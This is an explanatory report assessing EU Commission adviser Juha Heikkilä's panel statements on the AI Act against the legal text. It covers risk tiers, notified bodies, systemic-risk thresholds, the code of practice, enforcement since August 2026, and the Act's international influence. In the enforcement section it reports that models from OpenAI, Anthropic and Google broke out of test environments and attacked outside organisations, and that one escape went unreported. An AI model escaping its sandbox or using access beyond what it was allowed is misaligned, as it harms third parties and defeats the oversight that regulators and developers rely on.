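# Juha Heikkilä's public explanations of the EU AI Act to international audiences

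## Who Juha Heikkilä is and how he describes the Act's risk tiers

Juha Heikkilä is Adviser for Artificial Intelligence at the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, and works on the international side of the EU's AI strategy. His job includes explaining the AI Act to people outside the EU institutions. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, and a second regulation, the Digital Omnibus, amended it in July 2026. The Act bans a small number of uses of AI, sets conditions on a larger number it classes as high-risk, and leaves most other uses alone.

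Heikkilä joined the Commission in 1998 and became head of its Robotics and Artificial Intelligence unit in 2014, according to Aarhus University's conference biography, *Juha Heikkilä*. A unit he led was instrumental in developing the EU's 2018 AI strategy, according to the OECD's profile page, also titled *Juha Heikkilä*. On panels he speaks as an official, using "we" and "our estimate". He told one audience that the Commission joins international discussions partly to promote its goals and partly to keep the resulting declarations compatible with EU regulation. His remarks therefore present Commission policy and are best checked against the legal text.

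### Three panels and their transcripts

Transcripts exist for three of his panels. The first took place in Geneva on 29 May 2024, at the AI Governance Day of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology. Heikkilä spoke alongside senior officials from Japan, Switzerland, China, South Korea and the United States, and the moderator asked him how the EU would put the Act into practice.

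The second was on 26 June 2025 at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting in Norway. The policy institute IISD reported that the forum brought together UN agencies, companies, the technical community and civil society. The other speakers came from the OECD, the Indian government, Meta and the consultancy EY. The third was a half-hour session on 10 July 2025 at the AI for Good Global Summit, which the ITU hosts in Geneva, with a moderator from Amazon Web Services. IT-Online (2025) reported that more than 11,000 people from 169 countries attended the summit and a UN event alongside it, but this gives little indication of how many heard this session.

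None of the transcripts is an authoritative record. An AI system produced the fullest transcript of the first panel, Digital Watch's *State of play of major global AI Governance processes* (2024), which carries a warning about accuracy and gives Heikkilä's name as "Yuhua Haikila". The Norwegian panel has two versions to compare, the Internet Governance Forum's own captions in *Open Forum #30 High-level review of AI governance including the discussion* (2025) and Digital Watch's separate transcript, *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025).

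In the captions, many of the challenges of AI "know no boundaries"; in Digital Watch's transcript they "are actually boundaries", which makes no sense. But only Digital Watch's transcript includes the moderator, Yoichi Iida, telling Heikkilä that people find the Act "a little bit too strict". Heikkilä was replying to that criticism when he insisted that the Act's reach is limited. In the captions, he first says that the Act regulates "use of AI", where Digital Watch has "certain uses of AI". The difference matters because the Act leaves most uses alone.

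Some speaker labels are also wrong. The Norwegian transcript credits the last sentence of one of Heikkilä's answers to another panellist, and Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025), the transcript of the July panel, puts the start of one of his answers under the moderator's name.

The transcripts are good evidence for what he argued, in what order, and for figures and phrases that two versions share, but poor evidence that he used a particular word. The main check for the Geneva panels is the ITU's own coverage. ITU's *AI Governance Day* quotes a few of his sentences from 2024, and Acosta's *Governing advanced AI in practice* summarises what he said in 2025.

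### The four tiers

The European Commission's policy page *AI Act* sets out four levels of risk. The highest level covers prohibited practices such as social scoring, where someone rates people over time on their behaviour or personality and the score leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment. The second level covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs for recruiters. A provider (the company or body that develops a system and markets it under its own name) may sell a high-risk system only if it meets set requirements. The third level carries transparency duties. For example, a chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Systems at the lowest level, minimal risk, such as spam filters, face no such requirements under the Act.

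The European Commission lists nine prohibitions, while *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a web guide to the amendments, lists ten. The 2026 amendment added one clause on sexual imagery of real people without their consent and another on child sexual abuse material, and the Commission treats the two as one practice. Both clauses apply from 2 December 2026, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) explains.

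The levels also overlap more than the Commission's pyramid diagram suggests. A chatbot that interviews job applicants can be high-risk and also subject to the transparency duty. General-purpose models, the large models that many products are built on, have separate rules outside the pyramid.

Heikkilä tends to describe the tiers more simply. At the Internet Governance Forum he described uses that are too harmful or dangerous to allow, uses risky enough to need safeguards, and a remainder, which he put at 80 to 85 per cent of systems, that the Act would not affect. He left out the transparency tier, which covers chatbots.

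### One law for 27 countries, with limited reach

When the moderator in Geneva called the Act a "directive", Heikkilä noted in passing that it is a regulation. A regulation applies directly and in the same words in all 27 member states, whereas a directive sets a goal that each state writes into its own law, often with variations. In Norway he added the political argument for choosing a regulation, saying that without the Act, member states would have passed their own AI laws and companies would have faced a patchwork of national rules.

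The legal text mostly supports him, with some deliberate exceptions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that member states may keep or introduce rules that better protect workers when employers use AI systems. They may also decide whether to let their police use live facial recognition in public places, within the Act's limits, and may restrict remote biometric identification further. The Act does not cover national security. A company selling workplace software across the EU may therefore face stricter national employment rules in addition to the Act.

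He next claims that the Act intervenes only where necessary, because it regulates particular uses and not the technology. Under the Act, what counts as "necessary" depends largely on Article 6, which sets out two ways a system can be classified as high-risk.

Under the first route, which is based on product law, an AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU law already requires an outside assessor to check before sale. The European Commission has in mind cases such as AI in a surgical robot. The 2026 amendment narrowed this route. Software that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

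The second route to high-risk status is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A listed system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes that judgement and must document it before sale. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

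The amendment kept this risk-based design, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS noted in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*. The exact boundary of the high-risk tier is less settled. The law firm Paul, Weiss reported that the Commission's guidelines on it were still a draft when the amendment appeared in July 2026.

Heikkilä then explains enforcement through EU product-safety law, which he calls a well-established and functioning system. For toys, lifts or medical devices, the law sets requirements, and the manufacturer has to show before sale that the product meets them. A CE marking declares that it does, and national authorities police the market afterwards. The AI Act follows this system closely. For example, it defines a market surveillance authority by referring to the general EU regulation on market surveillance of products.

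The comparison accurately describes the Act's legal mechanisms, but it gives less reason to expect them to work equally well, because the Act also protects fundamental rights. Whether a ranking of job applicants is fair is a less well-defined question than whether a lift holds its rated load.

### Who checks a high-risk system before sale

Heikkilä's 2024 description of this point went well beyond what the law says. He said that "national notified bodies" check compliance with the Act before high-risk systems can go on the EU market. A notified body is an independent organisation, often a private testing company, that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. These assessments check, before sale, that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. He used the term three times in one answer, and the ITU printed the central sentence in almost the same words, so a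 transcription error is unlikely.

Article 43 gives notified bodies a much smaller role. In seven of the eight areas in Annex III, all except biometrics, the provider assesses its own system. The Act calls this internal control, and no notified body is involved, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 43*.

For biometric systems, the provider may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards (technical standards that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request) or equivalent specifications from the Commission. If it has not, or if no such standards exist, it must use a notified body. When the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a market surveillance authority replaces the notified body.

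AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the law for that product. Heikkilä's description fits these products best, because a product normally enters the high-risk class only if it needs an outside assessment anyway. Under the 2026 amendment, however, if the product law makes using an outside assessor optional, a manufacturer does not have to use one merely because the product contains a high-risk AI system.

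So the statement is true for many regulated products and some biometric systems, but wrong for hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring and most of the other uses people tend to worry about. The share of individual systems for which it is wrong is hard to estimate before the high-risk duties apply. A later change in the law can't explain the mismatch, because the original Act already contained the rule on the seven areas.

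Heikkilä's error would have led a listener in Geneva who knew nothing of EU product law to believe that an independent inspector examines every high-risk system. A short answer on a crowded panel has to leave things out, and self-assessment is ordinary in the product-safety system he was describing, where many CE-marked products are never examined by a notified body. The error also affects his suggestion that one "technocratic" indicator of the Act's success could be the number of systems that undergo conformity assessment and receive the CE marking. For seven areas out of eight, that number would largely be a count of companies' statements about their own products.

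Article 43 allows the Commission to move the seven areas, wholly or in part, to assessment by notified bodies. The Commission has to consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

### How quickly the high-risk list can change

In July 2025 Heikkilä addressed the problem of law lagging behind technology. He said the Act defines the "high-risk areas" in an annex, which the EU can update "much more quickly and much more easily" than it could revise the whole law.

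Heikkilä's comparison of the procedures is right. Article 7 lets the Commission change Annex III by delegated act, which it adopts itself and which the European Parliament and the Council of member states can block but do not have to pass. This power is narrower than his wording implies. The Commission may add or modify uses only within the eight existing areas, and only where the risk is at least equal to that of uses already on the list. To assess the risk, it must weigh eleven criteria, including how far people depend on the system's output and how easily someone can reverse a bad result. It may also remove a use that no longer poses significant risk, provided overall protection does not fall.

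The Commission cannot add a ninth area to the annex. If it concluded that AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or emotional support, were as risky as exam-scoring software, it would struggle to fit them into an existing area and would probably have to ask Parliament and the Council to amend the Act. A new kind of school software, by contrast, would fit under education. Acosta paraphrases the remark as referring to updates "in high-risk areas", which matches the law better than the transcript does. With only one transcript and one paraphrase, it is unclear whether the looser wording came from Heikkilä or the transcription software.

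The quick procedure does not apply to the prohibited tier either. The bans on sexual imagery needed a full legislative amendment, which took about eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to adoption in July 2026. That is fast for the EU, and it suggests that when the institutions are in a hurry, the difference in time between the two procedures can be smaller than he implied.

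### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a software company wants to sell employers a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The Act already sets out the duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as this one, but the 2026 amendment delayed them until December 2027.

The company first has to classify its tool. Annex III lists recruitment under employment. A program that only converted CVs into a standard format might be exempt from the high-risk tier as a narrow procedural task, but a ranking tool almost certainly would not be, because it profiles candidates by automatically evaluating their personal characteristics to predict how they will perform. If the company added a feature that inferred candidates' emotions from video interviews, the tool would risk moving from the high-risk tier to the prohibited one, since the Act bans emotion inference in the workplace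 except for medical or safety reasons.

The company must then run a risk management process throughout the tool's life and test the tool against metrics defined in advance. The training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the company has to check it for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. If it cannot otherwise detect or correct those biases, it may use sensitive data such as ethnic origin, under strict conditions that include deleting the data afterwards. It also has to prepare technical documentation, keep logs, and design the tool so that a human can oversee it.

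The company then carries out the conformity assessment itself. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, it verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks its design and development process. Under the external procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body would examine the quality system and the documentation, then keep the quality system under surveillance.

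Once satisfied, the company signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking, and registers itself and the tool in an EU database. It can then sell the tool in all 27 member states.

The national market surveillance authority is the first outside body with the legal power to examine the file, and it will usually do so after the tool is on sale. The company has to monitor how the tool performs in use and report serious incidents to the authority. Under the Act, these include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination against applicants can qualify. Rejected applicants can also complain to the authority. If the tool breaks the rules, the authority can order the company to correct it or take it off the market. Heikkilä described "strong" checks before and after sale. For this tool, the checks after sale therefore matter most, and they depend on each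 national authority's staffing and technical skill.

The German testing organisation VDE notes that a company must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, unless it planned and documented the change in its first assessment. Routine retraining described in the original file would not require a new assessment. If the first assessment covered only recruitment, selling the same tool to decide which existing employees to promote probably would, and the company would again carry out the assessment itself.

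## General-purpose models, systemic risk and the code of practice

According to Digital Watch, Heikkilä said in Geneva in May 2024 that the AI Act "doesn't regulate technology, but it regulates certain uses of technology", so context matters. He opened his remarks in Norway in June 2025 with the same point and rejected the common statement that the Act "regulates AI".

The claim that the Act regulates AI according to its use holds for the prohibitions and the high-risk list. The same language software can be high-risk when an employer uses it to rank job applicants and almost free of duties when a novelist uses it to check spelling. But Articles 51 to 55 place duties on providers of general-purpose models regardless of how customers use them. Every such provider must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers must also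 write technical documentation and give information to companies that build products on the model, although providers of free and open-source models are mostly exempt from these two duties.

The European Parliament's research service says more precisely that the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". It also notes that the Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by risk, and that Parliament and the Council later added the chapter on general-purpose models. Heikkilä's sentence is therefore a fair description of the law his institution proposed, but it covers only part of the law the EU adopted.

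Heikkilä knew that the Act also covered general-purpose models. In the same Geneva answer, he said that the rules for these models would apply after 12 months and that some of the models carried obligations beyond transparency. In Norway he did not mention these rules when he described the Act, but the moderator, Iida, brought up the code of practice immediately afterwards.

The duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, which is a commercial act, and the Act exempts research. A defender of the claim could cite both points, but they limit who has to comply without making the duties depend on how a model is used.

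### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

The Act adds duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities or reach of the most powerful models. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gives the examples of a model making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and a loss of control over the model.

A model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". These are hard to measure directly, so Article 51 presumes a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers). The provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that its model, exceptionally, carries no systemic risk. The Commission may reject the argument.

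The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold, using criteria that include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of business users.

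Engineers usually estimate training computation as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which gives the factor of 6.

Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens:

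6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25

This is 20 per cent over the threshold, so the Act presumes systemic risk. If the company had stopped training at 8 trillion tokens, the total would have been 9.6 × 10^24 and the presumption would not have applied, though the two models would probably perform similarly. The calculation is the same whether the company plans to sell a coding assistant or a homework tutor.

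For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the estimate should count only the active ones. A model with a trillion parameters that activates 50 billion per token would need about 3 × 10^24 operations for the same 10 trillion tokens, well under the threshold.

The threshold appears to be unchanged as of early December 2026, though the latest report directly about it dates from April. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it raised to spare local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for that year. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a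 looming test* that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, and that observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months.

The delay bears on Heikkilä's argument about quick updates, because a quick procedure only helps if the Commission decides to use it. The Commission can change the threshold, which is a single number, by delegated act, as it can the high-risk list. Nine months after the reported plans to brief member states, it had not changed the threshold. One argument for leaving it alone is that companies want to know in advance which rules will apply to them.

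### The added duties and the AI Office

Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must also:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

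In his 2024 remarks, Heikkilä extensively discussed the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. He said it would have "special powers" to evaluate general-purpose models and request measures from their providers, particularly where a model carries systemic risk. It would also coordinate the national authorities, support research and deployment, and cooperate with AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries had set up to test advanced models.

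In his view, the AI Office's role went beyond that of a safety institute because the Act protects health and fundamental rights as well as safety. He is right, but the AI Office's power to compel companies is probably the more important difference. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business news report, the AI Office can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and fine the provider (Article 101). The American safety institute, which another member of the Geneva panel described as doing technical work on security science, had no comparable powers and relied on developers to cooperate.

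The rules for general-purpose models started to apply a year after the Act entered into force, as Heikkilä said, but he also did not mention that the Commission could not enforce them for another year, until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the rules began have until August 2027 to comply.

### What he said about the code on the day it appeared

On the morning of 10 July 2025, Heikkilä told the audience at a panel in Geneva that the code of practice was "about to be published". The Commission published it later that day. The code is voluntary, and providers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

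Heikkilä said that independent chairs and co-chairs had led the drafting, with more than 1,000 stakeholders involved. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives a similar figure, "nearly 1,000", and adds that the drafters had originally meant to finish in May. His description of an open process has some outside support. Two weeks earlier in Norway, Iida, a former Japanese official, had said that Japanese companies were impressed by how much the draft reflected their comments.

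When the European Commission published the code, it explained that two of the three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The transparency chapter covers the documentation that providers must keep and pass on, and the copyright chapter covers matters such as respecting websites' machine-readable instructions not to crawl them. The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risks, and sets out how they should identify, assess and reduce those risks.

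Heikkilä stressed the code's flexibility. Signatories can in some cases choose how to put mitigation measures in place. The code refers to the "state of the art" in several places, so its requirements can change as the field does, and the Commission can have it reviewed, revised and clarified. These features make it less likely to go out of date than a fixed list of tests. But if the state of the art means what leading developers currently do, the companies under supervision partly set their own standard, a drawback Heikkilä did not mention.

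### "Presumption of compliance"

He then said that following the code would "obviously" be a "presumption of compliance" with the relevant provisions. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the Act, however, providers get a presumption of conformity only by complying with a harmonised standard, and only to the extent that the standard covers the duty in question. Until such a standard is published, they may "rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. No harmonised standard for these models existed when he spoke, so no provider could yet have had the presumption.

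A company might follow the safety chapter faithfully, and someone might still use its model to help carry out a serious cyberattack by a method that the company's risk assessment had missed. If following the code created a presumption of compliance, the Commission would have to show that the company had not complied. Instead, the company can present its adherence as evidence, and the Commission can weigh it and still find that the company did too little. The law firm Metaverse Law points out that, under the code's terms, adherence is not necessarily evidence of compliance.

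In day-to-day supervision the gap is narrower. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus on checking whether signatories adhere to the code, and they benefit from "increased trust". For a company with no incidents, that may feel much like a presumption. But it is a statement of enforcement policy, which the Commission can change, and it would not bind a court. (Only one transcript records the phrase.)

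### Who signed

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral had also signed by August 2025. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. About three weeks earlier, a Meta policy director had appeared with Heikkilä on the Norwegian panel. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

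A company that refuses the code must still comply with the Act. Meta, which refused it, has to show its compliance by other adequate means, which the Commission assesses. A company that opts out of a chapter, as xAI did with two, loses the code's benefits for the duties in that chapter. Signatories also get a place in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the code consistently.

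### Enforcement since August 2026

*The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. For companies, the higher figure is the limit.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Office now expected companies to have their documentation ready, and it asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55. It also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

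*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish blog TIC's en la Web, reports that more than 30 providers received requests. One set concerned the security of the most advanced models. Another concerned copyright and transparency, and was aimed especially at companies that had not published training summaries or had stayed out of voluntary talks.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Google reported a similar incident with a Gemini model in September. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report required by the Act on an earlier escape, in May, which involved the software library RubyGems. The duty to report was already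 in force then, although the Commission did not yet have enforcement powers.

OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the AI Office's first requests covered security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

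Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, and both the OpenAI and the Anthropic incidents happened during testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built on concepts such as "placing on the market". He said that using the AI Office's powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". The Commission says a provider's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run.

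That position is hard to reconcile with what Heikkilä told his audiences, because the Act regulates more than uses on either reading. If the duties begin with the pre-training run, the Act applies to the technology before anyone uses it. If the sceptical lawyers are right, the duties start later, when the model goes on sale, but they still apply whatever the buyers do with it.

Other critics accept that the powers exist but doubt that the Commission will use them fast enough. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. He told Soares that the AI Office needs political backing, resources and technical expertise "to act immediately". *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before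 the powers began. That is roughly one person for each provider that received a request. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, said that requests for training summaries were a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, raised a different problem with the AI Office's strongest tool, taking a model off the market. A provider can answer that it has already shut the model down and is using another. Pandit suggested checking whether signatories are keeping their commitments under the code, which include reassessing risks after serious incidents. Pandit also suggested spelling out what the AI Office could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until its provider fixes the problem.

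The Commission rejects the charge that it lacks the means. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Act "is fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The following week a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. These statements are a good response on legal powers, at least for models on the market, but they do not address the complaint about staff and speed.

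Heikkilä said in July 2025 that for people to trust AI rules, they need to know to what extent the measures were put into practice "and how effective they are". There is not yet enough public information to judge either for the rules on general-purpose models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

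## The Act as an example for other jurisdictions

Heikkilä makes a fairly modest case for the Act as a model. In Geneva in May 2024 he called it "the first comprehensive, horizontal, and legally binding regulation globally", as quoted by ITU. According to Digital Watch, he added later in the panel that other countries, which he did not name, had "followed suit" and were introducing or preparing legislation, while others relied on different measures. He said each jurisdiction would choose whatever suited it best.

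EU institutions have made stronger claims in writing. The European Commission says the Act "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) quotes the Council of member states as saying the Act "can set a global standard".

Heikkilä also spoke directly to foreign audiences in 2025, but neither of the two accounts cited here records him urging another government to copy the Act. In March he spoke to Japanese industry at an online seminar. The organisers' summary, EU-Japan Centre for Industrial Cooperation's *EU-Japan Digital Partnership Webinar*, reports that he asked for closer cooperation on understanding general-purpose models. In July he gave a keynote on the Act to officials from Europe and Latin America in São Paulo. The EU's diplomatic service describes the event in EEAS's *EU-LAC Digital Alliance* (2025) but does not quote him.

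The claim that the EU AI Act was first is accurate only with its qualifying adjectives, such as "comprehensive". At the same online seminar, Tagui Ichikawa of Hitotsubashi University said that China was the first country to regulate generative AI, and Peru passed a short, mainly promotional AI law in 2023. The US International Trade Administration's page *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act* supports the qualified claim, calling South Korea the second country after the EU to adopt a comprehensive framework.

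### Who has to comply, and what the EU will sign

The Act also binds foreign companies, which is different from being a precedent for other jurisdictions. In Norway, Heikkilä said that it applies equally to everyone who places AI systems on the EU market, "whether they are European, Asian, American", according to the captions in IGF's *High-level review of AI governance including the discussion* (2025).

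Article 2 supports him and goes further than he did, because it also covers providers and business users outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it. For example, the Act can apply to a company in Seoul that ranks job applications for a Dutch employer on its own servers and returns only the ranking, even if the company has never sold software in Europe. "Equally" is slightly inaccurate, because a foreign provider of a high-risk system must appoint a representative in the EU, which a European provider doesn't need.

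This reach gives companies abroad a reason to study the Act. It does not oblige their governments to pass anything similar.

Heikkilä made a still narrower point in Norway, that international commitments should be compatible with EU regulation. This limits what the EU will sign, and any government with a law on the subject has a similar limit. But it also gives the Act some influence in negotiations, since a text that needs the EU's agreement can't easily contradict the Act. In Geneva he had used "compatibility" more loosely, to mean that different national approaches should be able to work side by side.

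Compatibility in the stricter sense may not require much. Crum notes that the statement from the February 2025 Paris AI summit raises many of the same concerns as the Act without mentioning the Act as an inspiration. All EU member states and China supported the statement, while the US and the UK declined to sign it.

### The Hiroshima AI Process as common ground

In Norway, Heikkilä described international AI governance as almost chaotic, but said its many initiatives "go in the same direction". He argued that many of them share a risk-based approach, and gave the Hiroshima AI Process as an example. The G7 launched it in 2023 under Japan's presidency. It produced guiding principles for everyone who develops, provides or uses AI, and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced systems. About 50 countries and regions had joined a supporting Friends Group by May 2024. Companies can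 report on how they follow the code, and the OECD published the first 20 reports in April 2025. Iida, who moderated the Norwegian panel, called the reports a little difficult to read.

Hiroshi Yoshida, a Japanese vice-minister on the Geneva panel, said that under the Hiroshima documents, developers should evaluate risks before putting products on the market. The Act requires the same for high-risk systems. But "risk-based" means something different in each case. Under the Act, a use's risk tier determines the provider's legal duties, whereas under the Hiroshima code the developer looks for risks in its own system and decides how to reduce them. No authority can fine it for doing this badly. The code is closer to the Act's duties for models with systemic risk than to its tiers. A government can endorse the whole code and still reject a legal list of high-risk uses, as Japan has in effect done.

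Yoshida drew a different lesson from the same process. He wanted governance frameworks to be "interoperable", meaning that countries should agree on what developers have to do and let each government decide how to achieve it, for example through voluntary commitments. If this worked, a company might assess a model's risks once and use the assessment in both Japan and the EU. Heikkilä accepted the point and credited Yoshida with it. On this view, the Act is one way of reaching a shared goal, and other countries have no particular reason to choose it.

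Alan Davidson, a US assistant secretary of commerce, described the American approach on a panel in 2024. The Biden administration had started with voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies, then added an executive order and a safety institute. When the moderator asked what each speaker would borrow from the others, Davidson mentioned legislation and said the president wanted a bipartisan law. This was the closest anyone on the panel came to endorsing the EU's approach. Congress did not pass such a law before Biden left office, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

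Supporters of binding rules do not necessarily support the EU's version. On the July 2025 panel, Brian Tse, who heads the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, called for more binding regulation of the most powerful systems. According to Digital Watch, his examples were China's requirements that generative AI be registered before release and that AI-generated content carry labels.

Meta's Melinda Claybaugh said in Norway that the existing frameworks were similar at a high level. She wanted governments to connect them instead of writing more, and warned that companies would otherwise face fragmented rules for a technology that crosses borders. She did not criticise the Act by name, but her argument applies to it. Heikkilä presents the Act as a solution to fragmentation among the 27 member states, but it also adds another set of rules for companies that sell worldwide.

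### His call for fewer initiatives

Heikkilä agreed with part of this. He said in Norway that the multiplication of forums and initiatives was "not necessarily sustainable in the long run". He welcomed the merger of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that the EU helped found, with the OECD's AI work, because their expert communities had overlapped. Two weeks later in Geneva, he said that more initiatives had brought more monitoring and reporting requirements, which "can put burden on developers". He doubted that 12 months would be long enough to streamline them.

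Heikkilä gave no figures for the burden, but a large developer may describe its risk management in the safety framework it promised at the 2024 Seoul summit, again in a Hiroshima report, and a third time under the EU's code of practice. Streamlining international initiatives such as Hiroshima reporting, which is voluntary, would not remove the technical documentation and incident reports that the Act requires.

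Heikkilä also wanted the planned UN dialogue on AI governance to take place alongside existing UN events. The UN held the first dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside the AI for Good summit. The timing matched his request, though the dialogue is still an additional forum. In the EU's statement, EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the Commission's Roberto Viola called it the first dedicated meeting on AI governance for all UN members.

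### Laws in South Korea, Japan and Brazil

South Korea is the best evidence that others "followed suit". Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea* (Szczepanski, 2026) lists several features that also appear in the EU Act: transparency duties for generative AI, stricter rules for "high-impact" uses, safeguards for very powerful systems, and rules that apply to companies abroad.

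The Korean law differs greatly from the EU Act, though. It has no list of banned uses. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. The law also devotes much more of its text to promoting the industry than the EU Act does. It defines AI as technology that simulates human cognition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* (2025), while Article 3 of the EU Act, as adopted, refers to systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs.

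The evidence on the Act's influence is mixed. The Asia Business Daily reported in *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Laws and Regulations* that the Korean science ministry convened experts in April 2024 to review the Act while urging parliament to pass a Korean bill. But Korean politicians had been discussing a law since 2021, the year the Commission proposed the Act, and the newspaper credits a Korean legislator, Lee Hae-min, with proposing the term "high-impact AI". The ministry's vice-minister, Kang Do-hyun, sat on the Geneva panel with Heikkilä and traced Korea's ethical principles and guidelines to the OECD and the G20.

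Similar rules are therefore weak evidence that one government influenced another, because both may have faced the same problem or started from the OECD's principles. Copied details are better evidence, and one in the Korean law suggests a source other than the EU. Korea's threshold for very powerful systems is 10^26 operations of training computation, which is ten times the EU's figure but the same as the one in Biden's 2023 executive order.

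Japan's law has much less in common with the Act. Parliament passed it in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. Makiko Tsuda, a Cabinet Office official who spoke after Heikkilä at the March 2025 seminar, stressed that the bill contained no regulations or penalties and that its main goal was to promote AI. The law also has no risk tiers or prohibitions, so Japan is a counterexample if Heikkilä's "followed suit" means adopting hard law. Tsuda compared the law's new AI Strategy Headquarters to the EU's AI Office in some respects, but the headquarters draws up national policy, while the AI Office can also fine companies. Iida said in Norway that the law reflects the OECD principles in many places.

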